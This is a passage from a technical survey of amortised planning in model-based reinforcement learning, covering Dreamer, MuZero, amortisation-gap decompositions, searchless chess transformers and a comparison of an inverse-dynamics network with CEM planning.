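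Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer with PlaNet, which learns the same kind of world model but plans by search at each step. Over 20 simulated control tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, Dreamer averaged 823 after five million steps and PlaNet averaged 332. Dreamer also trained faster, taking 3 hours per million steps compared with PlaNet's 11. Some of the difference in score comes from Dreamer's critic rather than from amortisation, because the critic estimates rewards beyond the planning horizon and PlaNet counts only those within it. Without the critic, the actor was also limited to rewards within the horizon, and like PlaNet it succeeded only on tasks that need little foresight.

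Later versions of Dreamer gradually gave up passing gradients through the model. The alternative is an estimator called Reinforce, which uses the world model only to generate and score rollouts. Apart from some rescaling and a bonus for varied actions, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \left( V_t^\lambda - v(s_t) \right) \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

with the bracket treated as a fixed number. Actions that led to more reward than the critic expected become more likely, and the others become less likely. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which describes the second version, found Reinforce substantially better for Atari games and gradients through the model substantially better for continuous control. The third version uses Reinforce for both. With it, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, ran more than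 150 tasks on a single configuration.

Dreamer 4, the system that Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced in 2025, begins with cloning. It learns the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without any practice in the game itself. After training a world model on the recordings, it learns to predict the players' actions and the rewards. It then improves the cloned policy in imagined rollouts, with the main network of the world model frozen. The loss for this last phase is

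$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1-\alpha}{|\mathcal{D}^-|} \sum_{\mathcal{D}^-} \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{D}^+|} \sum_{\mathcal{D}^+} \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \frac{\beta}{N} \sum \mathrm{KL}\left[ \pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{prior}} \right].$$

The set $\mathcal{D}^+$ contains the imagined states where the return was at least as high as the critic expected, and $\mathcal{D}^-$ contains the rest. Only the sign of the difference matters, which keeps tasks with large rewards from dominating. The last term penalises the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, a frozen copy of the cloned policy.

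Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 one-hour test episodes, compared with 11% for a policy trained by cloning on top of the vision-language model Gemma 3. Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, in 0.7% of episodes. Hafner and colleagues report that training in imagination improved success rates and speed over cloning alone, with the largest gains on the hardest items. They used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU processors for training.

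Training in imagination has its own form of compounding error. As the policy changes, it visits states that were rare in the world model's training data, and it may learn to exploit the model's mistakes there. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. World-VLA-Loop uses an approach similar to DAgger's, but it updates the world model with rollouts from the latest policy. Dreamer 4's penalty has a related effect because it keeps the policy close to behaviour that the recordings cover.

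### Improving the search and the network together

Regression normally uses a fixed teacher, so the network is unlikely to plan better than the search it copies. *Expert iteration* improves the teacher as well. The network proposes actions, a search starts from them and finds better ones, and the network trains on those. The next search starts from better proposals, so it can find better plans with the same amount of computation.

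AlphaZero works this way. Let $p(a)$ be the network's probability for move $a$, $v$ its estimate of the game's result and $\pi(a)$ the move's share of visits in the tree search. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (r - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a),$$

where $r$ is the actual result of the game. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% and the search spends 480 of its 800 visits on it, training pushes the probability towards 60%. If the search divides its visits between two good moves, the network can do the same, so this loss does not produce a meaningless average.

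AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game. MuZero, its successor, searches with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and move probabilities. It trains the model and the policy together, so the training loop also works in video games, where the program has no access to the rules.

The loop depends on the search finding better actions than the network proposes. With continuous actions, a search with limited computation may fail to do so, in which case the network copies poor behaviour and stops improving. *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* (Byravan, Hasenclever et al., 2021) studies this problem in detail.

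### Amortising a planner for simulated robots

Byravan and colleagues used two simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" with 8 joints and the OP3, a small humanoid robot with 20. Each had to walk forwards, walk backwards and move into a series of target poses drawn from a set of thousands. The systems received joint angles and velocities instead of camera images, and the planner had access to the reward function.

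The first experiment tested planning with two fixed proposals, the distributions from which the search draws its actions. One was a Gaussian centred on zero, and the other was a network that imitated the movements of a successful agent but received no information about the target. The main planner was sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many rollouts one step at a time, copying the promising ones and dropping the others. It used 2,000 samples and planned 30 steps ahead. The table gives the average scores from the best settings that Byravan and colleagues found.

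| Proposal | Model used for planning | Ant, target poses | Humanoid, walking forwards | Humanoid, target poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | no planning | 197 | 5 | 9 |
| Gaussian | true simulator | 378 | 12 | 11 |
| Gaussian | learned model | 411 | 8 | 15 |
| Cloned | no planning | 56 | 277 | 36 |
| Cloned | true simulator | 373 | 112 | 178 |
| Cloned | learned model | 420 | 247 | 170 |
| Near-optimal agent | no planning | about 650 | about 480 | about 730 |

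On the humanoid's target poses, planning with a Gaussian proposal scored about 10, even with the true simulator. CEM did no better. Since the simulator was a perfect model, the failure came from the search. With 20 joints to control over 30 steps, a plan has 600 numbers, and 2,000 random samples are unlikely to include one that keeps the humanoid standing. The cloned proposal raised the score to 178, a large improvement but still only a quarter of the near-optimal agent's score. On forward walking, planning made the results worse. The cloned proposal scored 277 by itself and 112 when the planner refined its actions in the true simulator.

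In the second experiment, the proposal and the model learned from scratch. The planner chose about half of the actions and the network chose the rest, as teacher and network can share control in DAgger. Byravan and colleagues trained the network with MPO, a model-free algorithm that makes actions more likely if a critic rates them highly. MPO is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from experience that another policy or a planner generated.

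On the target-pose tasks, planning raised the scores during training. But when the network then acted without the planner, it did only about as well as a network trained with MPO and no planner at all. Byravan and colleagues suspect that the planner's actions differed too much from those the network would have chosen. They solved the problem by adding a cloning term to the objective:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \alpha \, \mathcal{J}_{\text{MPO}}(\theta) + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{s,a} \left[ \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right],$$

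where the states $s$ and actions $a$ come from the stored experience. With this term, the combined system learned faster and scored higher than every alternative, and its network kept that performance when it acted without planning.

Some of the gain did not come from the planner, because the cloning term also helped plain MPO, which copied only its own past actions. Byravan and colleagues think the cloning term may stop the policy from narrowing its choices too early. On the easier walking tasks, MPO alone already scored close to the maximum, so planning added little.

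The researchers also tested whether a model or a proposal learned on one task would speed up learning on another. Transferring the model brought little benefit, although a robot's body obeys the same physics in every task. This was true even when the old and new tasks were identical, and freezing the model was slightly worse than continuing to train it. A good model did not help the planner discover useful actions.

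Transferring the proposal sped up learning when the task stayed the same, but between different tasks it slowed learning and lowered the final score, especially for the humanoid. A proposal from forward walking was too narrow for the varied target poses. One from the target-pose task was broad but unlikely to include walking backwards.

Later work has extended amortisation to harder settings. Byravan and colleagues used joint measurements and a known reward, whereas Dreamer 4 learns from images and must also learn its rewards. It also combines cloning with reinforcement learning, but it copies people instead of a planner. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (*WPT*) trained a small autonomous-driving policy to imitate a larger one that had learned with the help of a world model. The small policy ran up to 4.9 times faster and kept most of the improvement.

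There is also better evidence that world models can transfer. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of Dreamer 4's world model on video from all three of Minecraft's worlds but gave it the players' actions for only one. In the other two, its predictions of actions' effects achieved 76% to 80% of the accuracy gained by training with all the actions, depending on the measure. But the experiment tested only these predictions, not whether a policy could use the transferred model to learn a new task faster. Byravan and colleagues had already found that accurate predictions were not enough when the planner lacked a good proposal.

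## The amortisation gap: where accuracy is lost

When an amortised planner leaves the block short of its target, the cause may be the world model rather than the network. If the model predicted the push wrongly, CEM could have failed too. To measure how much accuracy amortisation itself loses, we have to separate the network's errors from those of the model and the search.

### Splitting the shortfall

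As before, $f(y; x)$ is the cost that the world model predicts for plan $y$ in context $x$. Let $c(y; x)$ be the real cost when the robot carries out the plan. The comparison involves four plans for the same context:

- $\hat y$, the network's plan
- $y_s$, the plan that search returns
- $y^\star$, the plan with the lowest predicted cost
- $y^\circ$, the plan with the lowest real cost

The total shortfall is the real cost of the network's plan minus the lowest real cost. Leaving out $x$ for brevity, it splits as follows:

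$$c(\hat y) - c(y^\circ) = \underbrace{f(\hat y) - f(y_s)}_{\text{amortisation gap}} + \underbrace{f(y_s) - f(y^\star)}_{\text{search error}} + \underbrace{[c(\hat y) - f(\hat y)] + [f(y^\star) - c(y^\circ)]}_{\text{model error}}$$

The predicted costs cancel when we add up the right-hand side, so the equation always holds.

Suppose the model predicts that the network's plan will leave the block 4 cm from the target. CEM finds a plan that ends 2 cm away in the model, and the best plan in the model ends 1 cm away. When the robot carries out the network's plan, the block stops 6 cm away, although a perfect plan would have put it exactly on the target. The 6 cm shortfall consists of an amortisation gap of 2 cm, a search error of 1 cm and a model error of 3 cm.

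If the model's prediction is never wrong by more than some amount $\delta$, the model error is at most $2\delta$. The model error also depends on which plan the robot executes. A network that learned to match CEM exactly would close the 2 cm gap, but the model's prediction might be either more or less accurate for CEM's plan than for the network's original plan.

The amortisation gap is easy to measure because a designer can roll out the network's plan and the search's plan in the model and compare their costs. Search error is harder to measure because the best plan is usually unknown, though a much longer search can provide an estimate.

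### Where the idea comes from

The term comes from Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. In a variational autoencoder, the ELBO of the encoder's distribution $q$, written $\mathcal{L}[q]$, falls short of the image's true log-probability. Cremer and colleagues split the difference in two:

$$\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q] = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^\star]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^\star] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortisation gap}}$$

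Here $q^\star$ is the best distribution of the permitted type, such as the best bell curve. The approximation gap remains even with $q^\star$, because the true distribution may have a shape that no bell curve can match. To estimate $q^\star$, Cremer and colleagues ran Adam on each image until the ELBO stopped improving, so they were comparing the encoder with a search.

The gaps were measured in nats, a unit of log-probability where one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. When the encoder was restricted to bell curves, the amortisation gap made up 1.3 of the total 2.8 nats lost on handwritten digits, 4.2 of 7.3 on pictures of clothing and 37.5 of 52.2 on simplified colour photographs. So on the two harder datasets, most of the loss came from the encoder rather than from the restriction to bell curves.

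Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Many policy networks output the mean and variance of an action, and training adjusts the network to raise an objective $\mathcal{J}$ that combines a critic's estimate of future reward with a bonus for varied actions. An optimiser could instead find the best mean and variance for each state separately. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that results, then the network's policy $\pi_\phi$ satisfies

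$$\mathcal{J}(\pi_\phi) \le \mathcal{J}(\hat\pi),$$

and the difference is the amortisation gap. On a simulated hopping robot, the network's output was well away from the optimum in one state that they plotted, although the difference in $\mathcal{J}$ was fairly small. Marino and colleagues found only a minor effect on the finished policy's performance. They consider the effect on training more serious, because a policy that keeps missing the best actions also collects less useful experience.

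### Capacity, data and unfamiliar inputs

A network may fall short of search because it is too small to represent the solutions, because it had too few training examples, or because the test problems differ from those in training. Let $G_{\text{train}}(\theta)$ and $G_{\text{test}}(\theta)$ be the average amortisation gap on the two mixes of problems. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that training produced and $\theta^\star$ the best parameters the same network could have for the training mix. Then

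$$G_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{G_{\text{train}}(\theta^\star)}_{\text{capacity}} + \underbrace{G_{\text{train}}(\hat\theta) - G_{\text{train}}(\theta^\star)}_{\text{limited data}} + \underbrace{G_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta) - G_{\text{train}}(\hat\theta)}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}.$$

The middle term also includes any failure of the training procedure to find good parameters. Both $G_{\text{train}}$ terms average over the whole training mix, including problems that never came up during training.

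A small example gives each part a number. Suppose the context is a number $x$, the best solution is $x^2$, and a solution $y$ costs $(y - x^2)^2$. The model is exact and search finds $x^2$, so the network's entire cost is amortisation gap. The network is a straight line, which we fit to an unlimited supply of inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line with the lowest average cost is $x - \tfrac16$, and that cost is

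$$\int_0^1 \left(x - \tfrac16 - x^2\right)^2 dx = \tfrac{1}{180} \approx 0.0056.$$

With unlimited data, this loss comes entirely from capacity, because a straight line cannot follow a curve. If the network had only two training examples, at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, it would fit the line $y = x$, whose average loss between 0 and 1 is $\tfrac{1}{30}$, six times as much. The extra $\tfrac{1}{36}$ comes from limited data.

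At $x = 2$, the line fitted with unlimited data outputs about 1.83, but the correct solution is 4. The squared error is about 4.7, more than 800 times the training average, and nearly all of it arises because the input is outside the training range. Adding capacity would not reliably help, because a network flexible enough to match $x^2$ perfectly between 0 and 1 could still output almost anything at 2, where it has no training examples.

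A partly amortised planner can correct the answer by using the objective. Amos describes a standard form of this, which takes gradient steps from an initial guess:

$$y \leftarrow y - \alpha \nabla_y f(y; x).$$

With a step size of $\alpha = \tfrac14$, each step halves the distance between $y$ and $x^2$, which divides the objective by four. After five steps at $x = 2$, the objective has fallen from 4.7 to about 0.005, slightly below its average on familiar inputs. But the network's guess contributes little to this recovery, since six steps from 0 would reach a slightly lower value. The gradient helps because the objective is still correct at $x = 2$, where the network's guess is wrong.

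Reducing one part of the gap can increase another. When Cremer and colleagues gave the encoder 500 units per layer instead of 200, its gap on the training images of clothing fell from 4.2 to 3.1 nats. In another experiment, however, a larger encoder overfitted and did much worse on images outside the training set. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) therefore recommends deliberately restricting the encoder's capacity. A designer with a world model can also generate more training problems and run more searches.

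### When the network beats the search

Marino and colleagues compare a policy with the best possible one, so their gap cannot be negative. A gap measured against a real search can be negative, because the search may stop well short of the best plan and the network can then beat it. Take $x = 1$ in the example above, and suppose the search starts from 0 and has time for only one gradient step. It returns 0.5, which has a cost of 0.25. The line outputs $\tfrac56$, which has a cost of 0.03, so the gap is −0.22. The network's advantage cannot exceed the search error, because the network's plan cannot have a lower cost than the best plan.

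Something similar may have happened in Byravan and colleagues' experiments, where a simulated humanoid walked forwards better when the cloned network acted alone than when a planner refined its actions. A network can also improve on a noisy teacher. If CEM's plans scatter randomly around one good plan, regression averages them and removes some of the noise. Averaging does harm only when the plans differ in kind, such as when some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right.

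A network can also do better than search in the real environment while doing worse in the model. The difference in real cost is

$$c(\hat y) - c(y_s) = \underbrace{f(\hat y) - f(y_s)}_{\text{amortisation gap}} + [c(\hat y) - f(\hat y)] - [c(y_s) - f(y_s)].$$

Search looks for plans with low predicted costs, and some plans have low predicted costs only because the model is wrong about them. A thorough search is more likely to find these. Marino and colleagues found a similar problem when they replaced the usual policy network with one that refined its output over several rounds. This stronger optimiser made the critic's overestimates worse. Penalising actions for which two critics gave different estimates reduced the problem.

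A higher success rate for the network therefore doesn't prove that the amortisation gap is negative. If the network's plans also have lower predicted costs, the search was too weak. If their predicted costs are higher, the search was probably exploiting errors in the model.

### Removing search from MuZero

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested how much a trained agent loses without search at test time. They trained MuZero on eight tasks and compared agents that searched both in training and at test time with agents that searched only in training. The last column of the table gives the score without test-time search, scaled so that an untrained agent scores 0% and the full MuZero 100%.

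| Task | With search | Without search | Share of full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 620 | 203 | 32.6% |
| Go on a 9×9 board (share of games won) | 0.72 | 0.40 | 55.5% |
| Humanoid standing | 788 | 692 | 87.7% |
| Sokoban (share of puzzles solved) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 88.1% |
| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 | 41,960 | 92.5% |
| Cheetah running | 886 | 840 | 94.8% |
| Minipacman | 310 | 300 | 96.8% |
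| Hero | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100.3% |

The median was 90.3%, so on most of these tasks the policy network had learned nearly everything the search could contribute. The exceptions were Acrobot, where rewards are rare, and Go, where the opponent was a program that played at strong amateur level. The percentages also understate the loss in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The share of unsolved levels there rose from 3% to 15%.

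Search helped much more during training than at test time. Agents that looked only one step ahead in training and did not search at test time reached a median of 46.7%. Searching during training, both to choose actions and to produce targets for the policy, raised this to 90.3%. Searching at test time added the remaining 9.7 points.

More search at test time did not always help. Hamrick and colleagues tested trained agents on seven tasks with up to 625 simulations per decision, instead of the usual 10 to 50. Scores rose slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban but fell on Minipacman, and the median score was 4.7 points below normal. Accumulating errors in the learned model may explain the decline. Replacing the model with the true simulator helped, but the median gain over normal settings was only about 2 points.

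The type of search also mattered. Breadth-first search, which tries every action without using the policy, performed far worse than the policy alone, even with the true simulator. The value function was probably inaccurate for actions that the policy rarely takes, and breadth-first search relies on those estimates.

These results are from 2020 and concern one algorithm. They are task scores, so they reflect both the amortisation gap and model error. Hamrick and colleagues suspected that many popular test environments do not require sophisticated reasoning, which would make search look less useful than it is. Later work on chess provides a harder test, and because the rules of chess are known exactly, there is no error in predicting the next position.

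### Learning chess from Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labels, which one copy of Stockfish would have taken about 24 years to generate.

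The networks are transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with up to 270 million parameters. Given a position and a legal move, the network outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chance. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest expected winning chance. It does not look at the opponent's replies. Nearly all new games soon reach positions outside the training set, so the network cannot play well by memorising positions.

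Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that also included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. The results are in Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. The puzzle column shows the share of 10,000 puzzles for which each program found the complete correct sequence of moves.

| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
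|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, search with 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
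| Leela, search with 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms for each legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds for each position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The largest transformer was rated 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish, which corresponds to an expected score of about 8% against it. Stockfish also makes search errors, since it was 224 points stronger when it could divide about the same total time freely among the moves instead of spending 50 milliseconds on each. Among the self-taught programs, AlphaZero with search was 693 points stronger than its policy network alone and 478 points stronger than its value network alone. For Leela, the differences were 566 and 440 points.

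The amortised player averaged 57 milliseconds per move, compared with about 1,500 for Stockfish. But Leela's search took 116 milliseconds, only about twice as long as the amortised player, and was 559 points stronger.

The largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess in blitz, a fast form of chess. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, but the network rated only 2299 against other programs on the site. They suggest the gap may arise because people resign lost games while programs keep playing, because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

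### Why the chess network falls short

Both network size and the amount of training data affected playing strength. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo, but roughly doubling it to 270 million added only 40. In smaller experiments with 10,000 training games, networks of 7 million parameters or more overfitted. The overfitting disappeared with 100,000 games, and puzzle accuracy rose further with a million games.

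Adding layers helped only up to a point. A transformer with more layers could in principle carry out more steps of a search-like computation. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, and puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The deeper networks had narrower layers, so more depth might still help in a larger network.

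Better labels did not solve the problem either. A 9-million-parameter network solved 83.3% of puzzles when trained on labels from Stockfish at 500 milliseconds per move, compared with 84.0% at 50 milliseconds. The small network probably could not use all the information even in the 50-millisecond labels.

The type of label mattered more. With training data from the same million games, a network that predicted the value of each move beat one that copied Stockfish's chosen move by 492 Elo. The difference fell to 252 Elo when each network had 40 million labels, so about half of the original advantage came from the value network having roughly 30 times as many labels. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the copying network did worse because it learned only from the best moves and not from the others.

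Some errors came from the network's inputs and labels rather than its size. The input does not include the history of the game, so the network cannot detect when a move will repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. In won positions, Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced checkmate with the same 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty, so the labels did not favour the quicker win. The network could begin one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or even lose.

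In the terms used here, treating all checkmates as equal is an error in the objective, so a larger network trained on the same labels would reproduce it. A search that looks ahead to the end of the game can avoid the problem by committing to a particular checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues worked around it by calling Stockfish whenever the network rated its top five moves above 99%, which made the player partly amortised in those positions.

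The 270-million-parameter network also depends heavily on familiar positions. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), its play falls towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

### Searchless chess in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent results come from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). The team designed a transformer around the chessboard, with one input for each of the 64 squares and a mechanism that adapts to how pieces move. They trained it on games that an earlier Leela network played against itself with search. Monroe and colleagues fixed the rating of the 270-million-parameter transformer at 2299 to put their results on a similar scale.

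| Program without search | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Chessformer, policy (one pass) | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, value (one pass per legal move) | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |

With 191 million parameters, Chessformer's policy was 75 rating points stronger than the earlier transformer and used less than a fiftieth of the computation. Much of the earlier transformer's shortfall therefore came from its network design and training data rather than from a fixed limit on play without search. Chessformer's value version roughly equals the rating AlphaZero achieved with 400 simulations in the earlier tournament, but it is still about 390 points below Leela's rating with search there. Comparisons between tournaments are approximate.

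Better networks also make search stronger. Adding Chessformer to Leela's full search raised Leela's strength by more than 100 Elo, and versions of Leela with Chessformer beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. The gap between playing with and without search can therefore persist while both improve. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026, but these come from a separate list for chess programs and are not comparable with the figures above.

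In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue that training a network to imitate search prepares it poorly for playing without search. Leela's policy network learns to predict how often the search visited each move, but visit counts only roughly indicate which move is best for a player that cannot search afterwards. The training positions also come from games played with search rather than from the network's own play, which is the mismatch that DAgger addresses.

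To correct it, Miłosz and colleagues trained Chessformer's policy further by having it play against itself without search. The best version gained about 17 ± 8 Elo, and puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to at most 94.9%. The two versions they examined in detail mainly learned to choose good moves that the original network had ranked second or third. In the 390 failed positions where the original gave the correct move a probability below 5%, neither version learned to play it.

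The original network does worse on positions that require looking further ahead. It solved 99.9% of puzzles with a forced checkmate in one move, 92.6% in three moves and 58.0% in five. The extra chances to make a mistake in longer puzzles explain little of this decline. At its accuracy on one-move puzzles, the network would still play five correct moves in a row 99.7% of the time. Some chess networks appear to compute future moves internally, but evidently not far enough ahead to find these checkmates reliably.

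Puzzle accuracy is also a poor measure of playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network directly on puzzle solutions, its accuracy on new puzzles rose to 96.8% but its rating fell by 258 points. They caution against calling such networks grandmasters, because the evidence comes from fast online games and matches between programs. The main exception is a small exhibition in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), where a Leela policy network beat a human player rated above 2100 in all five games.

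Other designs build some lookahead into the network's output. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) replaced explicit search with a network trained to predict a sequence of future moves as part of choosing the next one.

Recent tests confirm that search still helps weaker networks. *CHSM8* (2026), which introduces chess networks that follow instructions about playing style, tested the program ChessLFM with and without its own search. Searching three moves deep raised its rating from 1687 to 2001, but each move took 759 milliseconds instead of 24. Two of the CHSM8 networks, using a single pass per move, were rated 50 to 70 points higher than ChessLFM with search.

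## Speed and success on the same world model

Chess programs search with exact rules, but a robot's planner usually has to search in an imperfect learned model, so a network that replaces the search could do worse or better. Nguyen and colleagues compared CEM with their goal-conditioned inverse dynamics model (GC-IDM) on LeWorldModel.

### How GC-IDM works

GC-IDM chooses each motor command from the current encoding, the goal encoding and the number of commands $h$ left. It learns to copy the demonstrators' commands by minimising the loss

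$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{t,h} \, \lVert g_\psi(z_t, z_{t+h}, h) - a_t \rVert^2 ,$$

where $g_\psi$ is the network, $z_t$ is the encoding of a recorded frame, $z_{t+h}$ is the encoding of a later frame that serves as the goal, and $a_t$ is the demonstrator's command. The network has 1.5 million parameters, about a seventh as many as LeWorldModel's predictor. Training takes about 20 minutes per task on one graphics processor.

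At test time, the controller runs a simple loop:

1. Encode the goal image once.
2. Encode the current camera image.
3. Count the commands left in the budget of 50.
4. Run the network, execute the command it outputs and return to step 2.

An earlier version took two consecutive encodings and output the command that led from one to the other. Its predictions accounted for 99.3% of the variation in the recorded commands. But planning with it required intermediate encodings, which Nguyen and colleagues took from a straight line between the start and goal encodings. This succeeded in only 34% of Two-Room episodes, because the straight line does not follow the route through the door. Correcting the path with the predictor and choosing among ten candidates raised success to 48%.

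GC-IDM does not need an intermediate path, because each training example pairs a goal with the first command of a route that actually led there. It accounts for only 20% of the variation in Two-Room's commands, yet it reaches every goal. Noise in the data probably explains part of this. Maes and colleagues recorded the Two-Room episodes with a simple program that heads for the door with some random noise, which no network can predict. Regression learns the average command, which points along the route.

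### Success and planning time

The table gives averages over three runs of 200 episodes each, with goals 25 commands away.

| Task | Success, GC-IDM | Success, CEM | Seconds per episode, GC-IDM | Seconds per episode, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 100.0% | 84.0% | 0.28 | 10.5 |
| Push-T | 84.2% | 82.5% | 0.32 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | 99.7% | 70.3% | 1.6 | 12.5 |
| OGBench-Cube | 98.7% | 67.0% | 9.2 | 20.1 |

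Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 episodes per run, for a total of eight settings. GC-IDM matched or beat CEM in all but one, Push-T with 50 episodes, where CEM succeeded in 89.3% and GC-IDM in 84.7%. Both differences between the methods on Push-T are smaller than the variation between GC-IDM's own runs, so it is fair to call Push-T a tie and the other three tasks a clear advantage for GC-IDM.

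The advantage on OGBench-Cube is larger than it looks. Sommer and Schilling found that a robot arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of the 25-step episodes, presumably because the cube often starts close enough to its target to count as a success. CEM's 67% is therefore only 11 percentage points above doing nothing.

GC-IDM reduced planning time by a factor of 104 to 130. Whole episodes sped up less, by a factor of 38 in Two-Room and 2.2 on OGBench-Cube, where simulating and drawing the scene takes about 9 seconds with either planner. These times come from many simulated episodes running in parallel on one processor, so the speedup could differ for a single robot.

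When Nguyen and colleagues trained GC-IDM on 90% of the episodes and tested it on the rest, its success rate stayed within a percentage point of the original results on every task.

Distance was a greater difficulty, at least on Push-T, where success fell from 94% for goals 5 commands away to 84.5% at 25 and 70% at 50. On OGBench-Cube it fell only from 98.5% to 93%, and on the other two tasks it stayed at 99% or above. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the fall on Push-T to longer sequences of contact between the arm and the block. The budget may also have contributed, since a goal 50 commands away leaves none spare to correct a bad push. They did not report CEM's success at these distances, so it is unclear whether success would have fallen less with search.

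### When training pays for itself

Suppose training takes $T$ seconds, and an episode takes $t_s$ seconds with search and $t_n$ seconds with the network. The network has repaid its training time after

$$N = \frac{T}{t_s - t_n}$$

episodes. In Two-Room, 20 minutes of training saves about 10.2 seconds per episode, so $N = 1200 / 10.2$, or about 117 episodes. The other three tasks give between 110 and 115.

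This estimate depends heavily on the settings and hardware for CEM. Running 10 rounds, as Maes and colleagues did in Two-Room, instead of 30 would cut planning time to about a third and raise the break-even point to about 360 episodes. Maes and colleagues also report planning times below one second, while the timings from Nguyen and colleagues come to about five seconds per plan. With two one-second plans per episode, the network would need at least 600 episodes to make up for 20 minutes of training, although faster hardware would presumably shorten the training too.

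The calculation leaves out the time spent designing the network, including the version that failed, and the effort of recording thousands of episodes. Here the world model needed the same recordings anyway, but a designer starting with a ready-made world model and no recordings would have to collect them. If the task changes, the network may need retraining, which starts the count again.

The formula also leaves out some of GC-IDM's benefits. It counts only time, so it doesn't account for GC-IDM's higher success rate. And a robot that has to respond within a tenth of a second can't wait several seconds for CEM, however few episodes it will run.

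### Giving search a better chance

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether CEM needed more computation. They tried 12 combinations of samples and rounds, from 60 to 30,000 rollouts per plan. Its best success rates were 86% in Two-Room, 76% on Reacher and 68% on OGBench-Cube, all well below GC-IDM's. On Push-T, CEM reached 90% and overtook GC-IDM, but used 35 times as much computation.

The other search methods they tested included a gradient-based planner, which used plain gradient descent and never succeeded in more than 34% of episodes. Sommer and Schilling used the Adam optimiser with the same world model and distance to the goal, and reached 94.7% in Two-Room, compared with 84% for CEM. Part of the gap in Two-Room therefore came from the choice of search method.

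None of these tests changed how often CEM replanned, which has a large effect on success in Push-T. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) ran CEM on 50 Push-T episodes with two replanning intervals. CEM succeeded in 90% of episodes when it executed all 25 commands before replanning, but in only 34% when it replanned after every 5.

The two success rates correspond to 45 and 17 episodes out of 50, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences need more caution because each episode is worth two percentage points at this sample size. Bansal and colleagues say that gaps below about eight points should not be treated as results. Their headline figure for Push-T, 98%, was the best of 11 sets of episodes, which averaged 94.5%.

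### A deadline that resets

More frequent replanning hurt CEM, even though it should correct more mistakes. This is probably because the cost measures only where a plan ends, 25 commands from now, so a plan that puts off most of the movement has the same cost as one that moves right away, provided both end in the same place. If the robot executes the whole plan, it reaches that end point. If it replans after 5 commands, the new plan also ends 25 commands later, which moves the deadline back by 5.

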